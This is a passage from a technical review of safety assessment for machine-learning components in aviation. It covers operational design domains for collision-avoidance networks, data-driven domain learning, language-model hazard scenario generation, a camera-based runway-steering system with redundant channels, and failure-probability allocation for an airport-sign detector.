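| Altitude | 10,000 to 66,000 ft | Difference of up to 10,000 ft either way | Not listed |
| Vertical rate | −5,000 to 5,000 ft/min | Same | Not listed |
| Airspeed | 0 to 600 kn | Not listed | Same |
| Horizontal acceleration | −1.5 to 1.5 g | Not listed | Same |
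| Distance to intruder | Not listed | Not listed | 0 to 122,000 ft |
| Time until loss of separation | Not listed | 0 to 60 s | 0 to 60 s |
| Own ability to climb or descend | At least 2,000 ft/min | Same | Not listed |
| Own ability to turn | At least 3° per second | Not listed | Same |
| Density of intruders | At most 0.06 per square nautical mile | Not listed | Not listed |
| Pilot reaction time | Not listed | 0 s | 0 s |
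| GPS error | Not listed | None | None |

Traffic density is part of the operational domain but not of the ODDs. The permitted maximum corresponds to about 75 aircraft within 20 nautical miles, but the team modelled an encounter with only one intruder. Crowded airspace is therefore mainly a problem for the conventional software that chooses between competing advice, and an assessment of the networks' ODDs alone would miss it.

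### What the longer list adds

The earlier MLEAP project for EASA described the same use with six parameters: the time to loss of separation, two angles, two speeds and the distance. The HCAS table has 18 rows, although the paper's text gives the number as 16. The rows beyond MLEAP's six parameters cover the airspace, the type and acceleration of both aircraft, the own aircraft's ability to turn, the pilot's reaction time and GPS error.

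Some of these rows matter in practice. If the list omitted the aircraft type, developers could fill the data set with helicopters, which move differently from aeroplanes. Advice to turn also depends on whether the aircraft can turn fast enough. But some of the finer list's ranges are narrower than MLEAP's, which extend to 101 seconds and about 185,000 feet.

The comparison also shows why an ODD should state units. MLEAP's list gave none, and Werner and colleagues label its speeds, which go up to 1,200, as feet per minute. That would make the top speed about 12 knots. The intended unit is almost certainly feet per second, which makes the top speed about 710 knots.

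The team searched for additional parameters and identified GPS error and pilot reaction time, but set both to zero. It set GPS error to zero because GPS is highly accurate and the team expected only uncommon causes, such as solar storms, to disturb it. This reasoning leaves out deliberate jamming and false signals. GPS error could also be a common cause of failure, because the system gets its own position from GPS and the intruder's position from the intruder's GPS. A regional disturbance could corrupt both.

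The ODD assumes a reaction time of zero, which follows earlier research but does not describe any human pilot. Read strictly, it therefore excludes every encounter with a human at the controls. If a pilot takes five seconds to begin a climb at 2,000 feet per minute, the aircraft will be about 170 feet lower than the ODD assumes for the rest of the climb.

Neither ODD table has a row for the network's previous advice, which seems to be an omission. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, by several of the same researchers, says that both networks base their advice partly on the advice they gave a moment earlier. The procedure has a group of "operating parameters" for inputs from elsewhere in the system, so previous advice would fit there even if it is considered part of the system and not of its surroundings.

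The column for distributions is also mostly empty. The team filled it in only for parameters with a single permitted value, because the other distributions depend on data that developers have not yet collected. The tables therefore give the limits of the input space but not the frequencies used in Pai's formula for the failure probability. By the team's own count, the procedure fully met about 72% of the requirements considered and partly met the rest.

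### Why separate ranges admit too much

A list of ranges also treats its parameters as independent. Take an invented data set with two groups of encounters. Turboprops fly at 10,000 to 20,000 feet and 150 to 250 knots, while jets fly at 30,000 to 45,000 feet and 400 to 500 knots. Listed separately, the ranges are 10,000 to 45,000 feet and 150 to 500 knots, and the data reach both ends of each. But the two groups together fill only about a fifth of the rectangle that these ranges define:

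(10,000 × 100 + 15,000 × 100) / (35,000 × 350) ≈ 0.20

The ODD allows combinations in the empty part that cause two different problems. An ordinary aeroplane cannot stay in the air at 150 knots and 45,000 feet, so testing that combination wastes effort. A jet can fly at 400 knots and 15,000 feet, but the developers have no data on how the network behaves there.

Werner and colleagues acknowledge this weakness in their table. It gives only the widest range that each parameter takes under any circumstances. It cannot make one parameter's range depend on another, such as the flight rules, or describe changes over time.

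*Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) describes the operational design domain (ODD) with environmental parameters such as air temperature, operational parameters such as speed, and system health parameters such as whether the component must cope with a failed sensor. Each parameter has a range and, where relevant, a distribution. The ranges together form a box, and the ODD can be a region of any shape inside it. This work contributed to the joint EUROCAE and SAE standard now in preparation.

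Their example is an ML component for take-off that uses altitude and Mach number, the ratio of the aircraft's speed to the local speed of sound. Its operational design domain (ODD) runs from Mach 0 to 0.4 and from 1,300 feet below sea level to 15,000 feet above it. The component's model has a smaller ODD, starting at sea level, because there are too few take-offs below sea level to learn from. Another part of the component must therefore handle those take-offs. The team classifies data by how it relates to an ODD.

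| Class | Meaning | Example for the take-off model |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Inside the ODD and consistent with the requirements | Mach 0.225 at 14,000 ft |
| Edge case | Exactly one parameter at its limit | Mach 0.1 at sea level |
| Feasible corner case | Several parameters at their limits, in a combination the component must handle | Mach 0.4 at sea level |
| Infeasible corner case | Several parameters at their limits, in a combination that does not occur | Mach 0 at 15,000 ft, where there are no runways |
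| Outlier | Outside the ODD | Mach 0.45 at 5,000 ft |
| Inlier | Inside the ODD only because of a data error | 20,000 ft wrongly scaled to 2,000 ft, at Mach 0.35 |
| Novelty | Inside the ODD only because its description lacks a parameter | Mach 0.3 at 14,000 ft, in air of a different temperature from that in the training data |

The classes depend on which ODD the analyst uses. A take-off from an airfield below sea level is an outlier for the model, but it can be nominal for the component that contains the model. For each class, the analyst also asks whether developers used the data in training, what effect such an input could have and which protection suits it. A check for extreme values helps with edge cases. Comparing independent sensors can detect an inlier, such as an altitude with a digit missing.

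Novelty data are the hardest to detect because they satisfy every parameter that an ODD monitor checks and differ only in features that are not listed. Occasionally the model's output goes outside its permitted range and reveals the problem, but plausible wrong answers within that range go undetected.

### Learning the conditions from recorded data

Developers can also work in the opposite direction and derive the ODD from data. The method in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* treats every recorded state as an anchor point. Around each anchor i it places a bell-shaped function αᵢ, which equals 1 at the anchor and falls towards 0 with distance. It then combines them:

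α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x)) × (1 − α₂(x)) × … × (1 − α_N(x))

A state x that scores 0.5 for one anchor, 0.4 for another and almost 0 for the rest gets a combined score of 1 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.7. It counts as inside the ODD if this score reaches a threshold. The spacing of the anchors determines how wide the functions are, so isolated records have little influence. To set the threshold, developers hold out some records and choose how many genuine states they are willing to exclude by mistake. If they also have examples of forbidden states, the program narrows the nearby functions until these examples all score low.

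The researchers tested the method on VCAS with 622,110 anchors and on HCAS with 385,925. They built the records from the ranges needed for safe operation and from earlier experiments, so the states are probably not from airline flights, although the researchers call this a real-world case. They compared the learned regions with known ODDs on a million test states for each system. More than 99% of the accepted states were inside the known ODD. However, with the threshold set to exclude 10% of genuine states, the method accepted only 59% of the test states inside the known ODD for VCAS and 46% for HCAS. The records did not cover large parts of the permitted space, and the method did not fill in those gaps.

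This caution is useful when the allowed region has a hole. A separate VCAS experiment created one by forbidding states with less than 300 feet of vertical separation and less than eight seconds to the closest approach. A convex hull, the smallest shape without dents or holes that contains the data, wrongly accepted 55% of the test states in the hole. Separate ranges have the same weakness in a more severe form. The new method accepted 4.2% of these states, and 0.55% once it received examples of forbidden states.

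The intruder flies level in all of the VCAS records, so the method drops its vertical rate, even though that parameter matters, and works with the remaining four. A climbing intruder would then count as inside the learned ODD as long as its other values resembled those in the records. In Kaakai and colleagues' terms, such an encounter is novelty data. The known ODD in the test also assumes a level intruder, so the high precision measured there does not account for this problem. Werner and colleagues' table, by contrast, allows the intruder a vertical rate of up to 5,000 feet per minute in either direction.

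The method has other limits, most of which the researchers acknowledge. It finds where data are dense rather than where operation is safe, so the ODD includes any unsafe conditions in the records unless someone labels them, and leaves out safe conditions that the records lack. The distance calculation treats headings of −179° and 179° as far apart, although they differ by only two degrees. In a synthetic test with five parameters and a fixed threshold of 0.5, the method accepted 86% of the points that it should have rejected, so the choice of threshold matters a great deal. The researchers did not test how mislabelled records, or conditions that change between development and service, affect the method.

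### Generating scenarios from incident reports

Incident reports can include circumstances that a designer may not have considered and a data recorder may not have captured. Mascia and colleagues use NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, to which pilots, controllers and others report voluntarily and in confidence. Each report has a narrative and a set of categories for such circumstances. One report describes a cargo flight that was climbing at night in cloud and icing when a flight control computer failed and communication broke down.

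The team's first program, HaGen, gives a language model the permitted categories and a result, such as an emergency declaration, and asks for a scenario that leads to that result. In HaGen+, a search algorithm first combines factors. It favours combinations whose parts have occurred with the result before, but it is not allowed to copy a past event. The language model then writes a narrative that fits the chosen combination. The analyst also sees the most similar real reports.

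The search algorithm scores plausibility by precedent, so a combination that occurred once counts as much as one that occurred a thousand times. This makes sense when looking for rare hazards, but it means the score is not a probability. The paper's two versions of the formula, which it treats as equal, give 1.5 and 0.67 for its own two-factor example. An analyst would need to know which version the software uses before ranking scenarios by score.

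The team worked with 9,964 reports and kept a fifth for testing. It tried three small language models from 2024 and generated 20 scenarios for each of ten results. In the team's chosen configuration, HaGen produced invalid output 13% of the time, for instance by choosing a category that does not exist. HaGen+ produced none, because its search algorithm can only pick valid categories. The spread in the narratives' realism scores also fell from 0.12 to 0.02.

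"Realism" here means similarity to the closest report in the test set. HaGen's factors averaged a distance of 0.54 from that report, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (nothing in common). The team found no significant difference between HaGen and the existing search and causal methods, although all of them beat random choice. HaGen+ is therefore more consistent, but nobody has shown that it finds more hazards. A sound scenario that resembles no past report scores poorly, so the measure works against discovery. No safety experts rated the scenarios. The reports also underrepresent catastrophes, since they come from people who noticed a problem and survived it.

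A more basic obstacle for collision avoidance is that HaGen+ omits the fields about a second aircraft. The team left them out to keep the prompts short, reasoning that incidents with several aircraft are rare. HaGen+ can therefore produce a scenario in which the crew take evasive action, but with no structured information about what they were avoiding. The narrative may mention an intruder, but the search cannot vary the intruder's type or movement. HaGen+ can still suggest circumstances around an encounter, such as a misunderstanding with air traffic control, and the team plans to add incidents with several aircraft.

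### A missing parameter and a wrong range

Engineers can correct a wrong range more easily than a missing parameter. In the take-off example, heavy cargo aircraft often exceed the upper limit of Mach 0.4. If the component's requirements should have covered them, the limit is wrong and might have to be 0.5. The first cargo flights will produce outliers that a monitor can flag, and the developers can then collect more data and raise the limit. But if the ODD lacks air temperature, a take-off in unusually warm air produces no outlier. The developers would first have to suspect temperature, then find the temperature for every existing record, and possibly retrain the model.

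The distinction depends on what the system can measure as well as on what is listed. PYCASX can compare an intruder's reported vertical rate with the limit of 5,000 feet per minute, but it can't check the pilot's reaction time until the pilot has reacted. The range listed for reaction time is wrong, but during the encounter that error is as hard to detect as a missing parameter. The operator could find it later by recording how long pilots take to follow the advice.

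Four factors from this case give a rough test of what each of the three methods can find. The entries below are judgements based on the methods' designs, not experimental results.

| External factor | Working from intended use | Learning from the VCAS records | HaGen+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder that climbs or descends | Found, with a range | Missed, because every recorded intruder flies level | Missed, because there are no fields for a second aircraft |
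| Intruder faster than the stated limit | Found only if standards or experts include such aircraft | Found only if the records contain one | Missed for the same reason |
| Slow reaction by the pilot | Found, then set to zero | Missed, because the records have no such parameter | Possibly suggested as a human factor, without a time in seconds |
| Disturbed satellite signal | Found, then assumed away | Missed, because the records have no such parameter | Possibly suggested as a navigation problem |

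Working from intended use does best here, as expected for a system with few inputs and detailed standards. The method's main failures came when the team set factors it had already identified to zero. A review for completeness should therefore check the values assigned to the factors as well as the list of factors. Under the procedure, any attribute missing from the operational domain is assumed to have no effect on the system, and developers have to validate that assumption. EASA relies on experts to review the ODD for correctness and completeness.

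Exhaustive testing can't settle the matter either, because a grid over the network's inputs and a search in simulation both cover only the parameters someone has included. The safety net has the same limit. It makes the compressed system agree with the original table, so if that table assumes an instant reaction, the system will give the same advice as the table, too late.

The best evidence of a missing parameter is probably an encounter in which every listed value was within its range and the advice still failed. Kaakai and colleagues expect developers to discover such cases in testing, when they validate the ODD, or from service data. To explain these cases, developers would have to record more than the listed parameters, including quantities they currently believe to be irrelevant.

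## Tracing darkness and image noise to a loss of steering on the runway

Darkness matters a great deal to a system that steers by camera, though not to a collision-avoidance network that receives numbers by radio. Paul and colleagues at GE Aerospace and GE Vernova analysed a camera-based system in a study that the FAA sponsored and published in July 2026. Their runway-alignment system would keep an aircraft's nose on the centreline after touchdown while the aircraft slows to a stop. It could help pilots or take over if they became incapacitated.

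The system is hypothetical. The team assumed DAL A, the strictest level, to test its safety arguments on a hard case. EASA does not currently accept ML components at that level, and the report carries a notice that it is not FAA policy.

The team considered three other applications, two of them battery monitors, and chose runway alignment partly because a trained network and its data were already public. However, that network came from research on slow taxiing in a simulator, and its designers did not build it for landings.

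### Three cameras and two numbers

The design has one camera on the nose and one on each wing. Each camera prepares its images and sends them to its own perception subsystem, which consists of an input filter and a trained network. The filter blocks images that differ too much from the training data. The network uses the remaining images to estimate the aircraft's sideways offset from the centreline and its heading, meaning its angle to the centreline.

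The flight management system, a computer that normally handles navigation, receives all three pairs of estimates. It determines a correction and sends commands to the autopilot, which steers. A person can override the autopilot in only one of the two versions. The team's data-flow diagram also shows the flight management system combining the estimates with information from other sensors, but none of the published requirements relies on those sensors.

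The image preparation comes from Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer's *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing* (2020). They wanted a network small enough for verification software to analyse, so they reduced each picture to 8 by 16 grey pixels. They cropped out the sky and the aircraft's nose, divided the rest into 128 squares, and averaged the 16 brightest pixels in each. They then shifted the values so that every image had the same average brightness, which helps the network work in different lighting.

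The filter receives images after that last step, so it cannot use average brightness to tell night from noon and would have to use something else, such as contrast. The shift also does not restore contrast that darkness or fog has removed, because it adds the same amount to every pixel.

The images come from a public collection, the *NASA ULI Aircraft Taxi Dataset* (Katz, Corso and colleagues, 2021). They show one runway at Grant County International Airport in the X-Plane 11 flight simulator, recorded once a second from a simulated Cessna 208B. The four groups are morning, afternoon, overcast and night, with no separate group for fog. All the images come from a camera on the right wing, so the results do not show how well the network would work with the nose or left-wing camera. Julian and colleagues had only suggested a left-wing camera as future work.

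### How lighting changes the error

Paul and colleagues report results for five networks, four trained on a different lighting condition each and one trained on all four. The complete set has 179,327 training images and 26,396 test images, divided almost equally among the conditions. The table gives the loss on the test images, which is the sum of the mean squared errors of the two outputs, so lower values are better.

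| Training images | Morning test | Afternoon test | Overcast test | Night test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morning | 2.32 | 4.74 | 2.94 | 103.40 |
| Afternoon | 3.91 | 3.27 | 3.27 | 68.90 |
| Overcast | 2.62 | 3.88 | 1.17 | 78.47 |
| Night | 69.61 | 71.08 | 58.09 | 21.59 |
| All four conditions | 3.23 | 3.73 | 2.73 | 15.74 |

The afternoon network's loss is 21 times as high at night as in the afternoon. Much of the increase comes from testing the network in a condition it wasn't trained for, since the night network does about as badly by day. But the night network also has a loss of 21.59 on night images, which it was trained on. Dark images probably contain less usable information about the runway markings, and more training images can only partly compensate for that.

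The network trained on all conditions does better at night than the other networks, and by day it is nearly as good as the specialists, apart from the overcast one. Its loss at night is still four to six times its daytime loss, which the team describes as "an order worse". Its average loss over all the test images is about 6.4. Night images make up only a quarter of the test set but account for 62% of the total loss, so the average would be higher for a cargo airline that lands mostly at night.

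### What the summed error says about safety

The loss is useful for comparing networks and finding the conditions in which they perform poorly. It is much less useful for judging whether the aircraft would stay on the runway, partly because it adds offset and heading errors together. The team does not give units, but if the offset is in metres and the heading in degrees, the night figure of 15.74 is a sum of squared metres and squared degrees. It could represent a typical offset error of about 4 metres with no heading error, or a typical heading error of about 4 degrees with no offset error.

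An aircraft that follows a constant offset error of 4 metres rolls parallel to the centreline, which may be acceptable on a wide runway. But an aircraft pointing 4 degrees off the centreline at 35 metres per second (about 68 knots) moves sideways at 2.4 metres per second, and without correction it would leave most runways within seconds.

An average also does not show how the errors are distributed. If the whole loss comes from the offset and none from the heading, the same loss could come from a network that is wrong by 4 metres on every night image, or from one that is exactly right on nine night images out of ten and wrong by 12.5 metres on the tenth.

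The mean squared error does put a limit on how common large errors can be. For any error size t,

share of images with an error larger than t ≤ mean squared error / t²

With a loss of 15.74, at most 63% of the night images can have an offset error of more than 5 metres. The limit for the afternoon images is 15%. The true shares are probably far lower, but they cannot be calculated from the loss. The error threshold t would have to be about 125 kilometres to bring the night limit down to 10⁻⁹, the target for a catastrophic failure condition.

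A safety assessment needs the probability that an error exceeds a stated limit. Boeing, for example, required a related taxiing system to stay within 1.5 metres of the centreline (Fremont, Chiu and colleagues, 2020, *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*). An analyst could count how often an estimate is wrong by more than such a limit, separately for each output and each lighting condition. This count would not be enough on its own, because errors in successive images may be related and the aircraft moves in response to each estimate.

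That response can help because the steering corrections largely cancel if one estimate is too far left and the next too far right. Julian and colleagues ran 400 simulations of their own network at taxiing speed, with simulated times from 9 am to 3 pm and four kinds of cloud. After 20 seconds the aircraft was on average 0.29 metres from the centreline, and never much more than a metre. But the corrections don't cancel if the error is always in the same direction. If the network reports the aircraft 3 metres to the left of its true position in every dark image, the autopilot will hold it 3 metres to the right of the centreline.

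### From the network to the aircraft

Paul and colleagues trace network errors up to the steering in their functional hazard assessment. The table combines their failure conditions with the requirements they wrote in response. They describe the list as representative, not complete.

| Level | Path to wrong steering | Path to no steering |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Common noise or distortion, such as tilt, that the training data lacked | Inputs that change over time, for example after a sensor update or recalibration |
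| Network and filter | Robustness failure: the network gives wrong estimates | Out-of-distribution input: the filter rejects the image, so there is no estimate |
| All perception subsystems together | Hazardously misleading correction data | Loss of correction data |
| Runway-alignment system | Incorrect lateral steering | Loss of lateral steering |
| Severity and minimum DAL | Catastrophic, A | Catastrophic, A |
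| Published mitigation | Augmented training data, and an alert when all three outputs disagree | None |

*SAVER* (2024), a paper on statistical checks of neural networks, shows that image noise can affect steering. It added random noise to every pixel in a similar taxiing task, with the simulated aircraft starting 5 metres from the centreline. It could not show that the aircraft had at least a 90% probability of being within 1 metre of the centreline after taxiing 100 metres.

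The filter is supposed to prevent wrong steering by blocking images that the network cannot handle. When it works, the system moves from the first path, a malfunction, to the second, a loss of function. The severity is still catastrophic, so filtering alone does not make the system safe.

It may still be worthwhile when a pilot is present. The team instructs analysts to consider whether a failure is announced and what the crew could do about it. A pilot who knows that the automatic steering has stopped can take over, but one who trusts a wrong estimate may react too late. This advantage exists only if someone on board can take over, and the hazard tables do not reflect it because they give both versions of the system the same severity.

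The table also omits a step between the network and the perception subsystems. A robustness failure or a rejected image affects one channel, but the failure conditions in the row below concern all the channels. Something must make the channels fail at the same time, and darkness or fog is an obvious candidate.

The published tables have no entry for darkness or fog. Under the team's FHA instructions, analysts should consider external failure conditions, including environmental ones, but the tables contain only functional ones. The environment appears only at the network level, where noise is mentioned as a cause. The tables therefore have no place to record how often the aircraft lands at night, how inaccurate the network is in the dark, or how to verify that the system can handle those conditions.

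Darkness can lead to either no steering or wrong steering, depending on the training data. For the network trained on afternoon images, night is out of distribution, so a good filter would reject night images and the aircraft would lose its steering. For the network trained on all conditions, night images are familiar, so the filter should let them pass. The system then steers by estimates with a loss of 15.74. Adding night images to the training data makes the network better at night, but it also changes the failure that darkness can cause from no steering to wrong steering.

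In their discussion, Paul and colleagues note that a network can give a wrong answer to an input that the filter was right to accept. They consider this acceptable because no model is perfect, but still classify it as a failure condition when it can contribute to a higher-level failure. This rule is sensible and fits darkness better than either of the two network failures in the tables.

The filter's response to fog is harder to predict. Thin fog might look enough like an overcast day to pass the filter, while dense fog might not. The most dangerous fog would probably be thick enough to cause large errors but thin enough for the filter to accept.

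### Two mitigations

The first mitigation is data augmentation, which requires developers to add altered images to the training data. These images must cover all known variations, apart from deliberate attacks, that can affect the output in the foreseeable operating conditions. For example, developers might add noise to an existing picture, tilt it slightly or reduce its contrast, while keeping the correct offset and heading as the answer.

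Augmentation is a reasonable response to noise and tilt, which are easy to imitate. Boeing's related network also improved when researchers retrained it on more varied simulated weather and lighting, although it still failed where another runway crossed its own. But the requirement covers only known variations, and it applies to the contents of the data, not the resulting performance. A developer could meet it by including every kind of darkness, even if the network still made large errors at night. Paul and colleagues note that they did not assess the requirement's quality.

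The second mitigation requires the flight management system to announce a failure when the outputs of all three channels disagree for ten consecutive cycles. Three channels are necessary because a single network cannot detect that its answer to an ordinary image is wrong. The next table shows what would happen if "disagree" means that each output differs from the other two.

| State of the three channels | Alert? | Likely result |
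|---|---|---|
| One wrong, two right | No | Correct steering if the flight management system follows the two that agree |
| Two wrong in the same way, one right | No | Wrong steering if it follows the two that agree |
| All wrong in different ways | Yes, after ten cycles | A person can take over, if there is one |
| All wrong in the same way | No | Wrong steering |
| All three filters reject their images | Not covered | Loss of steering |

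The requirement could also mean that the system must raise an alert whenever the three outputs are not all the same. That would detect two wrong channels, but a single wrong channel could then disable the whole system. If each channel is wrong on 1 landing in 1,000, this would happen on about 3 landings in 1,000, which is far too often for a system whose loss is catastrophic.

The requirement does not specify how long a cycle lasts or how large a disagreement has to be. The simulator images are one second apart, so at that rate ten cycles would take ten seconds. In that time, an aircraft pointing 2 degrees off the centreline at 35 metres per second would move about 12 metres sideways. At 20 cycles per second, it would move only about 0.6 metres before the alert. The same rule could therefore be adequate or useless, depending on the cycle length.

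### One night in front of three cameras

Redundancy looks very effective if the channels fail independently. Suppose that each channel is wrong on 1 landing in 1,000. The probability that all three are wrong is then

0.001 × 0.001 × 0.001 = 10⁻⁹

which just meets the target for a catastrophic failure condition. (The system works only during landing, so it makes sense to apply the target to each flight.)

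Now add a rare condition, such as a particular kind of fog, that is present on 1 landing in 10,000 and makes each channel wrong half the time. Even if the channels err independently within the fog, the probability that all three are wrong because of it is

0.0001 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 1.25 × 10⁻⁵

This is 12,500 times the target. The fog raises each channel's error rate only from 0.00100 to about 0.00105, so a developer who tested each channel separately would probably not notice the effect.

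The calculation also favors the design, because it assumes that all three channels must be wrong for the steering to fail. If the flight management system follows any two that agree, two wrong channels may be enough. With independent channels, at least two are wrong on about 3 landings in a million, which is already 3,000 times the target. In the fog, at least two are wrong half the time, which raises the overall probability to about 5 × 10⁻⁵. Whether the aircraft then steers wrongly depends on how similar the wrong outputs are.

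The training method gives a reason to expect the three networks to agree in darkness. Developers train them to minimise squared error, and when an image contains no useful information, the best guess by that measure is the average of the training answers. That average is probably close to the centreline, with the aircraft pointing straight ahead. In darkness, all three networks might therefore report that the aircraft is roughly where it should be, and no alert would follow while it drifted towards the edge. This is an inference from the training method, and the team did not test it. Networks can also behave erratically on unfamiliar images, in which case the alert would be more useful.

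Experiments outside aviation suggest that shared errors are normal. In *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?*, Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021) trained pairs of networks to recognise letters or everyday objects and measured the correlation between their errors, where 0 means no relation and 1 means they always fail together. The correlations ranged from 0.57 to 0.74. Using different network designs hardly changed them, but training the networks on separate images reduced them somewhat, for instance from 0.71 to 0.58 for letters.

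The same team derived an approximate formula for two networks with the same small error probability p and a correlation of ρ:

Pr(both wrong) ≈ ρ × p + p²

In the fog example, the correlation between two channels is only about 0.024, yet a joint error is more than 20 times as likely as it would be if the channels were independent. Gottschalk and colleagues showed five networks the same three-dimensional digit from different angles, which is closer to having three cameras, and found an average correlation of about 0.25, roughly ten times the value in the fog example. Their tiny images and high error rates do not carry over to runways, but different camera positions alone do not justify assuming independence.

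Testing for independence is also difficult. Gottschalk and colleagues calculated that showing a sufficiently low correlation between two networks takes roughly as much data as testing the complete system directly. Redundancy would then save little or no testing, even though reducing testing is one of the main reasons for relying on it.

The filters do not solve the problem. If all three detect the fog every time, the system loses its steering on 1 landing in 10,000, which is eight times as often as all three networks would have been wrong in the fog. An announced loss is better than an undetected error if a pilot can take over, but the fog limits the pilot's view as well as the cameras'.

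Darkness is a more serious case than this fog because it is more common. If one landing in five takes place at night, all three channels could be wrong together on at most 5 in a billion night landings to meet the target. Even if the channels failed independently, each could be wrong on no more than about 1 night landing in 600. A regulator might require the manufacturer to assign night a probability of 1, as the FAA usually expects for conditions that the design covers, which would tighten the limit to 1 in 1,000. Nobody can tell from the published losses whether the network comes near either limit.

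Even if the numbers were better, the manufacturer would have to satisfy the FAA's single-failure rule by showing that the three channels fail independently.

A designer could use different kinds of network in the three channels. In *Runway Sign Classifier* (2023), Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues used two dissimilar networks to raise a sign-reading system from DAL D to DAL C. Luettig, Akhiat and Daw (2024), in *ML meets aerospace*, called for dissimilar, redundant parts in a system that recognises emergency lights on an aircraft. Dissimilarity helps against mistakes peculiar to one design or training set, but it helps less against fog because fog removes the runway markings from every image.

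A more promising option is a sensor that works without a view of the runway, such as a receiver for the radio beam that marks the centreline at many large airports. The design already allows the flight management system to use other sensors. The team would need a requirement to compare the cameras with this sensor, and another for what happens when the sensor is unavailable. Alternatively, the manufacturer could prohibit using the system at night and in fog, but this would make a backup for incapacitated pilots much less useful.

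### Where the safety argument has gaps

The hazard assessment is part of a wider attempt to find a new route to certification. According to Delseny and colleagues, the FAA began work in 2016 on a small set of properties that would be enough to justify certifying a product. There are three of these Overarching Properties:

- Intent: the defined behaviour is correct and complete compared with what people want from the system.
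- Correctness: the implementation behaves as defined under foreseeable operating conditions.
- Innocuity: anything in the implementation that the defined behaviour does not require has no unacceptable impact.

Paul and colleagues turn each property into a claim supported by premises, each of which needs evidence. They apply this method only to the filter and network. Manufacturers could certify the conventional hardware and software with existing standards. Delseny and colleagues point out that the properties are too abstract to serve as a complete means of compliance. The value of the method therefore depends on the details that engineers supply for a particular system.

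The published requirements have several gaps when checked against the properties. The network outputs a heading and an offset, but the two functional requirements mention only the heading. A component that calculated the heading perfectly and ignored the offset would satisfy both. That is a problem for Intent, because an aircraft can point straight down the runway while rolling along its edge.

Neither requirement states how accurate the heading must be or in what lighting. Without a tolerance, no test result could show that the network performs too badly at night, so Correctness has little content. The requirements also cover both approach and landing, whereas the simulator images show an aircraft moving along the runway.

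Innocuity is the hardest property to show for a neural network. In conventional software, engineers can look for code that no requirement calls for and check whether it could do harm. They usually cannot do this with a network, because its parameters have no separate purposes. The proposed solution is to identify every failure condition of the component and mitigate each one, either in the component or in the system that receives its output. If this is done completely, no part of the network can have an unacceptable impact.

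The logic is sound, but it depends on the list being complete. The team acknowledges in a footnote that completeness is hard to prove for real-world systems, and elsewhere that the foreseeable conditions will usually be unbounded. Even the short published list includes a failure without a specific mitigation, the loss of data when all the filters reject their images. The alert does not cover this failure because there are no outputs to compare.

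These gaps would be serious in an application for approval, but they are less surprising in a research example that the team wrote to improve its arguments. The exercise led the team to add the assumption that images are prepared the same way in development, testing and service. It also led the team to extend the Innocuity argument to requirements on the flight management system, after concluding that a single network could not detect its own wrong answers.

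### What remains open

Paul and colleagues end by asking how to define an abnormal input when the inputs are as complex as images, which the filter's designer would need to know. They also leave open how to test whether a data set represents complicated operating conditions, how to detect a network's failures during operation, and whether the arguments can include some explanation of the network's design.

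The question most relevant to darkness and fog is how to assign a network a failure probability like that of a conventional sensor. The fault tree requires this figure for each important lighting condition, along with the probability that several channels fail together. The 1 in 1,000 used above is invented, and the simulator results don't supply a real figure. To derive one, an analyst would first have to decide what counts as a wrong estimate and how many successive wrong estimates endanger the aircraft.

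## Putting a probability on a missed airport sign

A wrong answer is easier to define for a system that looks for airport signs than for one that estimates a position. The system either detects the sign or misses it, and a miss becomes dangerous once the crew have too little distance left to stop. *Safety Assessment of a Machine Learning-Based Aircraft Emergency Braking System* (Dmitriev, Rhein and colleagues, 2024) assesses a system of this kind. A forward-facing camera films the airport while the aircraft taxis, and a neural network looks for the No Entry signs that mark restricted areas. After confirming a sign, the system can warn the crew or apply the brakes.

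Pai adapted the design a year later and worked out how often the network may miss a sign in a single image if the system is to meet its quantitative safety objective. Pai believes this is the first systematic derivation of its kind, and parts of the work have informed the committees writing the joint EUROCAE and SAE standard. The derivation covers the warning to the crew but not the automatic braking, and Pai did not test a network against the resulting requirements.

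### Dividing the safety objective

The crew could lose the warning without knowing it, or the warning could malfunction. Dmitriev and colleagues rated both failure conditions as minor, with an objective of 10⁻³ per flight hour, because pilots look for the signs themselves and the system helps only if they are distracted.

The top event in Pai's fault tree is a malfunction of the warning, either a false alert when there is no sign or a missing alert when there is one. The table lists the causes Pai considers.

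| Possible cause | In the fault tree? |
|---|---|
| The flight warning system, which announces hazards to the crew, gives a wrong indication | Yes |
| The software of the warning system or the braking controller contains a logic error | No, because fault trees normally exclude errors in conventional software |
| Other hardware fails at random | Yes, as one combined event |
| The ML component confirms a sign that is not there | Yes |
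| The ML component fails to confirm a sign that is there | Yes |

Dmitriev and colleagues treated a missing alert as a loss of function. Pai correctly calls this a mistake, because the alert can be missing while the whole system is available. For example, a network that cannot make out a sign in fog reports no sign. This is also the correct output on a taxiway without signs, so the crew has no indication that they have lost their protection.

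Dmitriev and colleagues assumed an average flight of four hours, over which the objective of 10⁻³ per hour amounts to 4 × 10⁻³ per flight. They allocated a tenth of that, 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight, to signs that the system misses because of the network. They assumed two No Entry signs per flight, so they halved the figure to 2 × 10⁻⁴. Pai describes the result as a limit per flight or per taxi operation, but it is a limit per sign, since the two signs together account for the full 4 × 10⁻⁴.

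Multiplying by four hours gives a lenient limit for a system that works only on the ground. With the same shares, the FAA's per-flight rule for large aeroplanes would give a limit of 5 × 10⁻⁵ per sign.

### From one alert to twelve images

The system bases each decision on 12 successive images. The number depends on a top taxiing speed of 30 knots (15.4 metres per second), a pilot reaction time of 3 seconds, braking at 6 metres per second squared and a maximum detection distance of 85 metres. The aircraft covers about 46 metres while the pilot reacts and 20 metres while it brakes. That leaves 19 metres, or about 1.2 seconds, to detect the sign, so the network has to process roughly ten images per second.

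An external factor can use up this time even when the network makes no mistake. On a slippery taxiway where the aircraft can brake only half as hard, it needs about 86 metres to react and stop, so even a perfect network that recognised the sign at 85 metres would be slightly too late.

The ML component's post-processing confirms a sign if the network has detected it in at least 6 of the 12 images, in any order. Seven misses therefore mean no alert. Pai assumes that the network misses the sign in each image with the same probability p, independently of the other images. The number of misses then follows the binomial distribution:

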